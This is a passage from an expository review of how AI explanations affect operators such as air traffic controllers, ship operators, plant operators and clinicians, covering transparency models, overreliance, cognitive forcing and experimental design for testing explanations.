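Aircraft, ships and chemical reactors keep changing while the operator reads an explanation, unlike the circuit boards in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, where factory workers had about ten seconds for each board. An air traffic controller may have only minutes to respond to a warning that two aircraft will pass too close together, and needs part of that time to watch other aircraft and talk to pilots. An explanation may be out of date by the time the controller has read it. The system may also act again shortly, so the controller needs to know what it will do next as well as why it gave the warning.

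### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates this with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, infers their objective from their positions, and judges how likely they are to attack.

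When a system handles part of the work, the operator has to keep track of the system too. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what its display should show. In this literature, an agent is any system that pursues goals with some independence, such as a robot or a planning program, and transparency is how well the display lets the operator follow it. The model has three levels:

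- Level 1 shows the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions.
- Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
- Level 3 shows what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

The model's designers do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They also suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. According to Bhaskara, nobody had tested this idea as of 2017.

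### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

An invented conflict alert shows what each level adds. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 48 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and B is 52 miles from it. After t minutes, the distance between them in miles is:

d(t) = √[(8t − 48)² + (8t − 52)²]

An air traffic controller must keep two aircraft, A and B, at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If neither changes course, they will be less than 5 miles apart after 5 minutes 53 seconds and will pass 2.8 miles apart 22 seconds later. An AI system recommends that B descend.

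| Level | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | Conflict between A and B. Recommended action: B descends to 34,000 feet |
| 2: reasoning | Both aircraft are at 35,000 feet on crossing tracks. No other traffic is due at 34,000 feet. A turn would lengthen B's flight |
| 3: projections and uncertainty | Without action, they pass 2.8 miles apart, or 2.1 to 3.6 miles if B's speed is off by up to 10 knots. With the descent, B reaches 34,000 feet 100 seconds after the controller starts to speak |

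The controller can see from the range in level 3 that waiting for a better speed reading won't help, because the aircraft pass too close at every value in that range.

The advice would be wrong if the controller had just cleared a third aircraft to climb to 34,000 feet and the system had no record of it. A controller who remembered the clearance could reject the advice from level 1 alone. Level 2 would make the mistake easier to catch because it shows the false assumption. Level 3 would help only if the display also showed the projected positions of all nearby aircraft, so the controller could notice that one was missing.

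The 100 seconds include 20 for the instruction and the pilot's reply, 20 for the crew to start the descent and 60 for the descent itself. That leaves the controller 4 minutes 13 seconds to decide, enough time to read all three levels. If the alert had come only two minutes before the aircraft were too close, the controller would have had 20 seconds. Showing only the action and its outcome would save time but hide the false assumption. A designer could avoid this by putting the assumption most likely to be wrong next to the recommended action.

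### Where the other explanation types fit

A feature-based explanation belongs mainly to level 2. It might show that the shared altitude and crossing tracks contributed most to this alert, but the controller can already see both on the radar. Similar past conflicts would also help explain the reasoning, and could help with projection if the display showed how long earlier aircraft took to descend. But neither type of explanation shows what the system is trying to do, what it will do next or how long the operator has left.

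Counterfactual explanations are more useful here than on the ward, because a controller can directly change an input such as an aircraft's speed. "No alert would have sounded if B were flying 29 knots slower" therefore also describes a possible solution, but it quickly goes out of date. One minute later B would have to slow by 34 knots, and after three minutes by 54. If a controller waited three minutes and then used the original figure, the aircraft would pass only 4 miles apart. These figures assume that B slows instantly, so a real instruction would need a larger reduction.

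A written explanation can include all three levels, but the controller has to read it while doing everything else.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students played the role of an operator managing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. One showed only the basic plan, without explanation. Another added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third included that reasoning and also showed uncertainty, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

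The agent's first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Bhaskara gives the rates for the second and third displays, and the gains between displays imply those for the first:

| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Response time and workload did not increase with the amount of information.

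This is unusually good evidence for explanations, because participants followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. A display that only made them more compliant could not have done both. Adding uncertainty barely changed how often they followed right advice but raised rejection of wrong advice by 14 points.

If the second plan was right whenever the first was wrong, these rates give overall accuracies of about 68%, 80% and 86%, compared with 62.5% for always taking the first plan. But if the agent had been right 95% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have been about 89% accurate even with the fullest display, which is less accurate than the agent.

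Two conditions in the experiment also favored explanations. First, the agent made its mistakes because of outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intent. Participants received this information in messages, so they could compare it with the factors in the agent's reasoning. The radiologists who had to interpret a faint shadow had no such independent evidence. Second, the supporting information on the display was always accurate, whereas a post hoc explanation of a real model may not be.

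### When more information stops helping

Later experiments had less consistent results. Wright and colleagues tested a convoy-planning agent called RoboLeader. Operators saw its recommendation to change route either alone, with a reason such as dense fog, or with both the reason and the age of the report. Those who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the recommendation alone. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of this benefit.

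The age of a report matters because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, but an operator who reads "1 hour" still doesn't know whether it has. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Jessie Chen and colleagues, suggests that this ambiguity caused the harm. Mercado and colleagues' display tied uncertainty to a particular factor in the plan, which may have made the uncertainty information easier to use.

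In a second RoboLeader experiment, operators also had information about both routes. The reasons then helped little, and they seemed to harm the performance of operators who described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation may add less when operators can compare the options themselves.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness directly, using a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They paused the simulation and asked participants about the robot's state, its reasoning and what would happen next. Adding predicted outcomes to a display of the robot's reasoning helped participants understand that reasoning and predict the robot's future state. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, although it had helped participants in Mercado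 and colleagues' planning study. That study required people to reject bad plans, and uncertainty may be more useful for that task than for understanding a robot.

The experiments also produced different results for response time. Stowers and colleagues replicated the vehicle-planning study with a modified display. Performance was again best with the most information and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond. They had to read text and sliding scales in a separate area below the map, so the layout may have slowed them down. An earlier study by Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but increased decision time and workload.

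A few extra seconds hardly matter to a planner with several minutes, but they would use up much of the controller's 20 seconds in the late version of the aircraft alert. Bhaskara notes that the effects of transparency under time pressure still need testing. Workload scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Participants usually give them after finishing a task, so a brief overload may not show up.

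### Ships that steer themselves

Developers expect some future ships to sail with no navigator on board. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe et al. describe operators on shore who would monitor such ships and take over when necessary. The operators would have to understand how the system interprets the surrounding traffic without being able to look out of a window.

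Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a review of 17 experiments. When operators responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent and whether the information appeared in the operator's main display.

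Van de Merwe then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they look for when avoiding a collision, and developed displays with another group of five. This resembles the question-based approach in the previous section, because the design started from what navigators check. In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload. Unlike the students in the vehicle experiments, the participants were trained for the job. However, their task was to interpret the system's information, so the results are better evidence of how well they understood a manoeuvre than of whether they would have stopped a wrong one.

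Better projections may also encourage operators to watch and do nothing. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants preferred the layers of information that helped them project what would happen next. But the added layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decisions. An operator on shore who waits because the projected track looks safe may leave the ship less room to turn if the projection is wrong.

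An explanation given before an encounter takes up no time during it. In the first of two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants did a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. Telling them beforehand which attributes of the situation the aid used made them follow it more often, and their performance improved. However, if the aid was usually right, following it more often could by itself explain the improvement.

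### Chemical plants and process control

Operators in a plant's control room supervise many pumps, valves and controllers, some of which adjust themselves. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on making such automation visible. Benefits appeared in the first two, where the automation worked on individual components, but not in the third, where it took over whole procedures.

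An operator can check an automatic valve by comparing its position with the flow through it. A procedure may be harder to check because it has many steps, and whether the current one is right may depend on an earlier one. This could explain why transparency did not help in the third experiment. But that experiment also put the information on separate displays for the agent, which operators may have had trouble combining with their view of the plant.

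Newer experiments with AI advice often leave the effect of the explanation unclear. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 47 participants dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes each:

- an automatic pressure controller failed, so the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand
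- the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to start a slow backup while limiting the fall in pressure
- a temperature controller failed and further alarms followed, so the operator had to control the reactor's temperature while a field worker dealt with the fault

Both groups had on-screen procedures for every alarm. One group also had a box with the AI system's suggestions, which gave the root cause of a predicted failure, a short version of the right procedure and sometimes an exact setting for a controller. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI system reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness.

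The comparison shows the effect of the whole suggestion box. The box explained failures by naming the root cause, but it also predicted them before the alarms sounded and saved operators from searching through the procedures. Either of these could have reduced workload even if no one read the root cause. A study could isolate the effect of the explanation by adding a third group that received the same warnings, procedures and settings without the root cause.

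The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as optimal and counted departures from them as operator errors. That is reasonable if the settings are optimal, but an operator who rejected a bad recommendation would also have been counted as making an error.

The system has a safeguard against bad settings. One model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, calculates a range for each setting, and a second, learned model calculates an exact value. If the exact value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This can keep some wrong advice from the operator, but it would not catch a wrong value within the range.

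The same paper cites an experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear plant operators. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. This too is evidence for decision support as a whole.

The suggestion box also combines a description of the situation (the root cause) with an instruction to the operator (the recommended setting). Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. Testing the two messages separately would show whether the same is true in a control room, where an operator facing too many alarms may prefer an instruction.

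### Air traffic control and aviation guidance

Controllers also have their own ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft. One might turn the aircraft behind, while another would change an altitude. A controller who rejects a recommended turn may have found a mistake, not understood the reasoning, or preferred another solution. In simulations with air traffic controllers, researchers in the European project MAHALO independently varied how closely the advice matched a controller's own style and how much the display explained. Researchers who vary only the explanation could mistake disagreement about style for distrust of the system.

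The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also separates explanations for operators from those for other groups in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. What EASA calls operational explainability is for the people who use a system in service, such as pilots and controllers. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine it after an incident.

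In the case of the two crossing aircraft, an engineer might need feature contributions across thousands of alerts to find out whether the system handles slow aircraft badly. An investigator would need a recording of what information the system had at the time, which would show that the third aircraft's clearance was missing. Both can spend days on their analysis, but the controller needs to see the assumption about 34,000 feet before giving the instruction. In its paper, EASA asks developers to decide when an explanation should appear, based on how urgent the situation is and what the user needs.

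The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI in aviation, which builds on this work.

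## Why operators accept wrong advice, and designs meant to prevent it

An operator who has time to read an explanation may still accept wrong advice. One well-known cause is automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's answer as settled and stop looking for evidence against it. Developers hope that explanations will counter this bias. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe how that should work. The operator receives unsafe advice, reads the explanation, notices that it is flawed or does not fit the patient, and rejects the advice. Researchers have offered three main accounts of why this often fails.

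### Three accounts of overreliance

Operators may accept advice merely because it comes with an explanation, which they take as a sign that the system is competent. If so, explanations should make operators accept more advice, whether right or wrong, and a poor explanation should persuade them about as well as a good one.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found part of this pattern. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT law school exam, with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Every group with advice saw the system's confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with advice and confidence, and 88% with highlights supporting the advice added. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the recommended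 answer raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. On book reviews, it instead improved accuracy after wrong advice by 5%. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and may have learned to rely on it less.

These results show that explanations made people more compliant, but not why. People might trust any explanation, or they might have found these particular ones convincing. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues that comes closer to separating these possibilities. Advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality did not seem to matter.

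*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of a right answer. If so, overreliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, or when mistakes have worse consequences for the operator.

*In Search of Verifiability* attributes the problem to the explanations. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and reading them carefully cannot prove that the answer is right. On this account, extra attention or pay should help little unless the explanation lets operators check the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where it judges that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others they did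 not, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation. The split is striking, but the paper classified the explanations itself when the results were already public, so knowing the results could have influenced the classification.

### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose an AI system labels 8,633 as not prime. Someone who checks this without an explanation, by dividing by each prime in turn, needs 24 divisions to find a factor. If the explanation is "89 × 97", they can check it with one multiplication. For the number 91, the explanation "7 × 13" saves little, because the fourth division already finds a factor. An explanation that the last digit influenced the model most would not help with either number.

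Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the same idea with mazes. They asked 340 people online to pick the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people followed wrong advice. In large mazes (50 by 50), it made them follow wrong advice less often. Another 170 people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right", and followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw no explanation. That result counts against the sign-of-competence account, at least for mazes, because adding an explanation did not by itself make people more trusting.

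A calculation with invented numbers shows how effort could produce this pattern. Suppose the system is wrong in one maze out of five, and a participant would work for up to 100 seconds to avoid a wrong answer. For that participant, accepting the advice unchecked is as bad, on average, as 0.2 × 100 = 20 seconds of work. Checking takes the time to follow the path, plus the time to solve the maze whenever the path fails.

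| | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | 20 | 10 | 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 20 | 60 | 6 + 0.2 × 60 = 18 |
| Large maze, path in words | 20 | 60 | 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 |

In the small maze, the participant would look for the exit even without an explanation. In the large maze, checking is better than accepting only if the path is highlighted. Higher stakes also change the choice. If a wrong answer were as bad as 400 seconds of work, accepting would be as bad, on average, as 80 seconds of work, and solving even the large maze without help would be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues confirmed this effect with 114 people, who followed wrong advice less often when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

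The same calculation suggests that checking is harder to justify when a system is very accurate. If the system is wrong in one case out of 50, checking the highlighted path in the large maze is worthwhile only when an error is at least as bad as 360 seconds of work. A missed cancer is far worse than that, but most of the harm falls on the patient rather than on the radiologist who does the checking.

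Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. However, software that can detect the illegal step could withhold the advice instead. A hospital's image model usually has no such test for unsupported answers.

Even a good check may reveal wrong advice without identifying the right answer. A path through a wall, for example, shows that the argument is wrong but not which exit is right. *In Search of Verifiability* also considers a maze with three exits, where the operator must decide which is nearest, and predicts that showing a path to one exit would help little because the operator would still have to find paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Diagnosis often requires a similar comparison. A marked shadow may support one disease, but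 the radiologist also needs to know how well it fits the alternatives.

### How much attention explanations get

Nagendran and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite. In each of six sepsis cases simulated with a mannequin, the physician prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the physician could change the doses. In two of the cases, the researchers deliberately made the recommendation unsafe.

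The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which is not a clear difference, though the study was too small to rule one out. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

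This is weak evidence that physicians neglect useful explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them for longer might have revealed nothing. The physicians had also chosen their own doses first, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme, so they could often recognise the danger without help. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which probably describes the same simulations, reports that physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. A human colleague could persuade a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation.

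Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI system's prediction, then gave a final answer. Some also saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step.

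The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who got that far missed it. They later concluded that this was a poor test of whether people took the task seriously. The prediction in that case matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the second step when the system agreed with them. Skipping an explanation can be a sensible way to save time, but explanations then offer little protection when the operator and the system make the same mistake.

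Spending more time reading did not reliably help either. Participants spent the longest on text explanations, about four times as long as on a prediction alone. Among those without experience of AI who read the text, 76.7% changed a wrong answer when the system was right, but 73.3% also abandoned a right answer when the system was wrong. These are descriptive figures for a subgroup, but they suggest that the text persuaded people without helping them tell good predictions from bad. The verification account predicts this result, because a list of influential facts cannot show whether a particular student will drop out.

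Some people avoid explanations altogether. In a loan experiment by Alex Chan, participants often chose not to see them.

### Evidence for each option

If operators tend to settle on whatever the system recommends, a developer could remove the recommendation. In evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system presents evidence for and against several options and the operator chooses. For the patient with fast breathing and high lactate, an invented screen might show:

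| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening infection | Temperature has risen since the morning | Blood pressure is steady |
| Recent seizure | A note records a seizure 20 minutes ago | Lactate was already high an hour ago |

The nurse can check each entry, and the table offers no answer to accept by default. *In Search of Verifiability* suggests that such a display may reduce fixation on one answer but require more mental effort. An operator in a hurry also loses the main benefit of an accurate system, which is being able to simply follow its answer. The nurse still depends on the software to choose the evidence, and can't tell from the table if it has left out a third possible cause.

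Bansal and colleagues tested a partial version that still recommended an answer but also showed the case for the second-choice answer. In a pilot with beer reviews, people who saw both cases were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the case for the recommendation. But in the main experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays.

The researchers then built an adaptive version, which showed an argument for the runner-up only when the system's confidence was low. People agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but they were not significantly more accurate than when they saw the advice with only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer themselves. The system also made some mistakes with high confidence, and in those cases the adaptive display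 showed only the argument for the wrong answer.

Cabitza and colleagues have tested two related designs in medicine. One presents opposing explanations that support different answers. The other shows similar cases first, and produced the gain described earlier, about two percentage points among 16 readers. That result is encouraging, but with so few readers it is not strong evidence that the order of information prevents overreliance.

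### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing the screen so that operators have to think before accepting advice. They may have to wait for an explanation to appear, or record a decision before seeing the advice. Recording a decision first should prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it.

*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants in the study performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Other experiments that asked people for their own answer first had mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite one by Fogliato and colleagues in which people became less likely to agree with the system, and another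 by Green and Chen in which people and the system performed better together.

A first answer can also be hard to give up. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it when the system disagreed. This reluctance protects correct answers but makes underreliance more likely when the first answer is wrong.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

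Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested a forced first judgement while an AI system gradually failed. The 48 participants, whom the paper describes as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The system's advice was right for 90% of the sounds in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. Participants knew only that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier validation.

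The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the advice before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound on their own, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

The advice was either "normal" or "abnormal", with no explanation. The two pictures of the sound on the screen showed the recording, not the system's reasons. The trial therefore tests forced first judgements with unexplained advice.

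Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there was the share of advice that participants rejected. Those who saw the advice first rejected 65% of it, while those who judged first rejected 52%. Given the reported spread of scores, this 12.5-point gap could reflect anything from a 2-point advantage for judging first to a 27-point disadvantage. However, the groups differed significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks (p = 0.037). The trial doesn't support the idea that judging first protects against a failing system, but it provides only limited evidence that judging first does harm.

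In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. As a result, they can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong advice. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed as well.

Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but confidence in those answers fell during the experiment. Their final answers were worse because the advice led them to abandon right answers. Only six of the 48 mentioned the system's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether it had changed.

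Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the published accuracy of 96% made participants doubt themselves rather than the system. The earlier formula for disagreements shows why this would be reasonable at first. If a physician is 80% accurate and the system 96%, and their mistakes are independent, the system is right in 86% of their disagreements. When the system's accuracy drops to 60% in the second block, it is right in only 27% of them. A physician who still believed the 96% figure would therefore defer to the system in disagreements where the physician was usually right.

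*In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes two ways of judging a decision to rely on advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the operator had good reason to expect the system to do better than they would. By the second standard, a participant who deferred early on made a sound decision using out-of-date information, which thinking harder about each heartbeat would not have corrected.

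### When a first judgement should help

Recording a first answer reveals disagreements, but does not resolve them. Suppose an operator is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the system is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's first answer right | 720 | 80 |
| Operator's first answer wrong | 180 | 20 |

The operator and the system disagree in 260 of the 1,000 cases. An operator who always keeps their first answer is 80% accurate, and one who always follows the advice is 90% accurate. Resolving every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy to 98%. To do better than the system alone, the operator has to resolve more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. In the other 740 cases they agree, so nothing prompts the operator to recheck the 20 that both got wrong.

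A forced first judgement should therefore help most when the operator has a way to settle a disagreement with the AI. The factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study could look again at the reference image of a faultless board. A doctor might repeat a measurement or order another test, but participants in the heart sound study could only replay the same recording. An explanation that lets the operator verify the advice could make the second look quicker, which is why *In Search of Verifiability* suggests combining such explanations with cognitive forcing.

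Comparing the operator's first answers with the advice also helps only if those answers are accurate enough. A novice who is right 60% of the time would disagree with the same system in 42% of cases, and the system would be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. The comparison also helps less when the operator and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

Some decisions are too urgent for operators to record their own answer first. An air traffic controller, for example, may have only 20 seconds to act. A ward nurse has often already heard the alarm, but could still examine the patient and note an impression before opening the dashboard, so that at least the reasons behind the score don't influence what the nurse notices.

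## How to test an explanation before and after deployment

Explanations that help in one task can fail in another, so a hospital should test an explanation with its own nurses and alarms before relying on it. Few developers run any such test. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user trial" or "human evaluation" and could miss an experiment whose abstract mentioned only radiologists. But even if the search missed nine in ten of these experiments, the share would be just 7%.

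Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### What to compare

The participants should be the operators who will use the system. They should do the real task within its usual time limit and have all their usual options, including escalation. For the ward alarm, the hospital could randomly assign nurses to four groups:

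| Group | What the nurse sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | The patient's readings | Shows how well nurses do without the system |
| Unexplained advice | The readings and the alarm | Shows what the alarm adds |
| Explained advice | The readings, the alarm and its explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the alarm |
| Placebo | The readings, the alarm and an explanation with no useful content | Shows whether the explanation's content matters |

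A hospital comparing several types of explanation needs a group of nurses for each. It also needs to measure how accurate the system is on its own on the same cases, to see whether the nurses improve on it. The hospital should report the nurses' accuracy separately for when the system's advice was right and when it was wrong, because overall accuracy can rise while nurses catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

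Without the right comparison group, a test can fail to show whether an explanation helped. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could explain both improvements. A group that read the images twice without heatmaps would have shown how much the second look contributed.

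Researchers omit the placebo group more often than any other. An explanation can change decisions whatever it says, because it gives operators more to read and may make the system look competent. If nurses do better with the real explanation than with unexplained advice, but equally well with a placebo, the real explanation's content probably didn't cause the improvement. The real explanation also has to beat unexplained advice, since it could beat a placebo only because the placebo misled nurses.

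In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues showed fraud analysts two kinds of placebo explanations. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in an order's timestamp. A hospital could use the bars from a different patient's alarm as a placebo, which would look more convincing. It could do this only with archived cases, because a false explanation could harm a patient who is still being treated.

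### How many wrong cases are enough

Suppose nurses correctly override 25% of wrong alarms when they see no explanation, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. These risks correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 326

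Each group therefore needs 326 decisions about wrong advice, if every decision comes from a different nurse. Several decisions by one nurse carry less information, because a nurse who doubts one alarm is likely to doubt the next. To allow for this, multiply by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong cases per nurse and ρ measures how alike one nurse's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.1, an assumption that a pilot study could check, the numbers are:

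| Wrong cases per nurse | Decisions needed per group | Nurses needed per group | Chance of detecting the rise with 50 nurses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 326 | 19% |
| 2 | 359 | 180 | 32% |
| 10 | 620 | 62 | 71% |
| 20 | 946 | 48 | 82% |

A test with 50 nurses per group and two wrong-advice cases per nurse would fail to detect the improvement about two times in three. A statistically significant result would overstate the improvement, because the observed difference would have to be at least 13 points to reach significance, and the true difference is 10. The ChestAId trial also used two wrong-advice cases per physician but had about 200 wrong-advice readings in each group. It would have detected a 10-point improvement a little under 60% of the time.

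The cases the system gets wrong should also differ from one another. If every nurse sees the same two mistakes, recruiting more nurses gives a more precise answer about those two but reveals little about the system's other mistakes.

Collecting enough mistakes takes time when the system is accurate. If 90% of its advice is right, a nurse has to judge 100 cases to see about ten mistakes. The hospital could shorten the test by adding more mistakes, then use the system's normal accuracy to estimate the results on the ward. But nurses who keep seeing wrong advice may become more sceptical than they would be at work, and no calculation can fully correct for that.

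### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much an experiment's design can affect its result. An online retailer's model gives each order a risk score. Software approves most low-scoring orders and rejects most high-scoring ones, and analysts review those in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts the order data alone, then added the score, then an explanation listing the six features that contributed most to it. The features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

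The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly with the data alone, 51.0% with the score and 56.5–59.7% with the score and an explanation. The explanations seem to undo much of the harm done by the score, but their gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen a sample large enough to detect differences of 15 points, and the largest gain was under nine points.

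Amarasinghe and colleagues made the task more realistic. They used the actual 15% fraud rate among reviewed orders and let analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also used 500 orders in each condition, compared with 200 or 300 in the first experiment.

They measured money as well as accuracy, because anyone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time. Their main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order cost three times its value, blocking a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value, and approving a legitimate one was worth four times its value, including the customer's future business. If all orders had the same value, approving every order would lose (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13.2% of the possible revenue.

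| | Order data only | With score | With score and real explanation | With score and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.7–11.6% | 9.0–9.7% |
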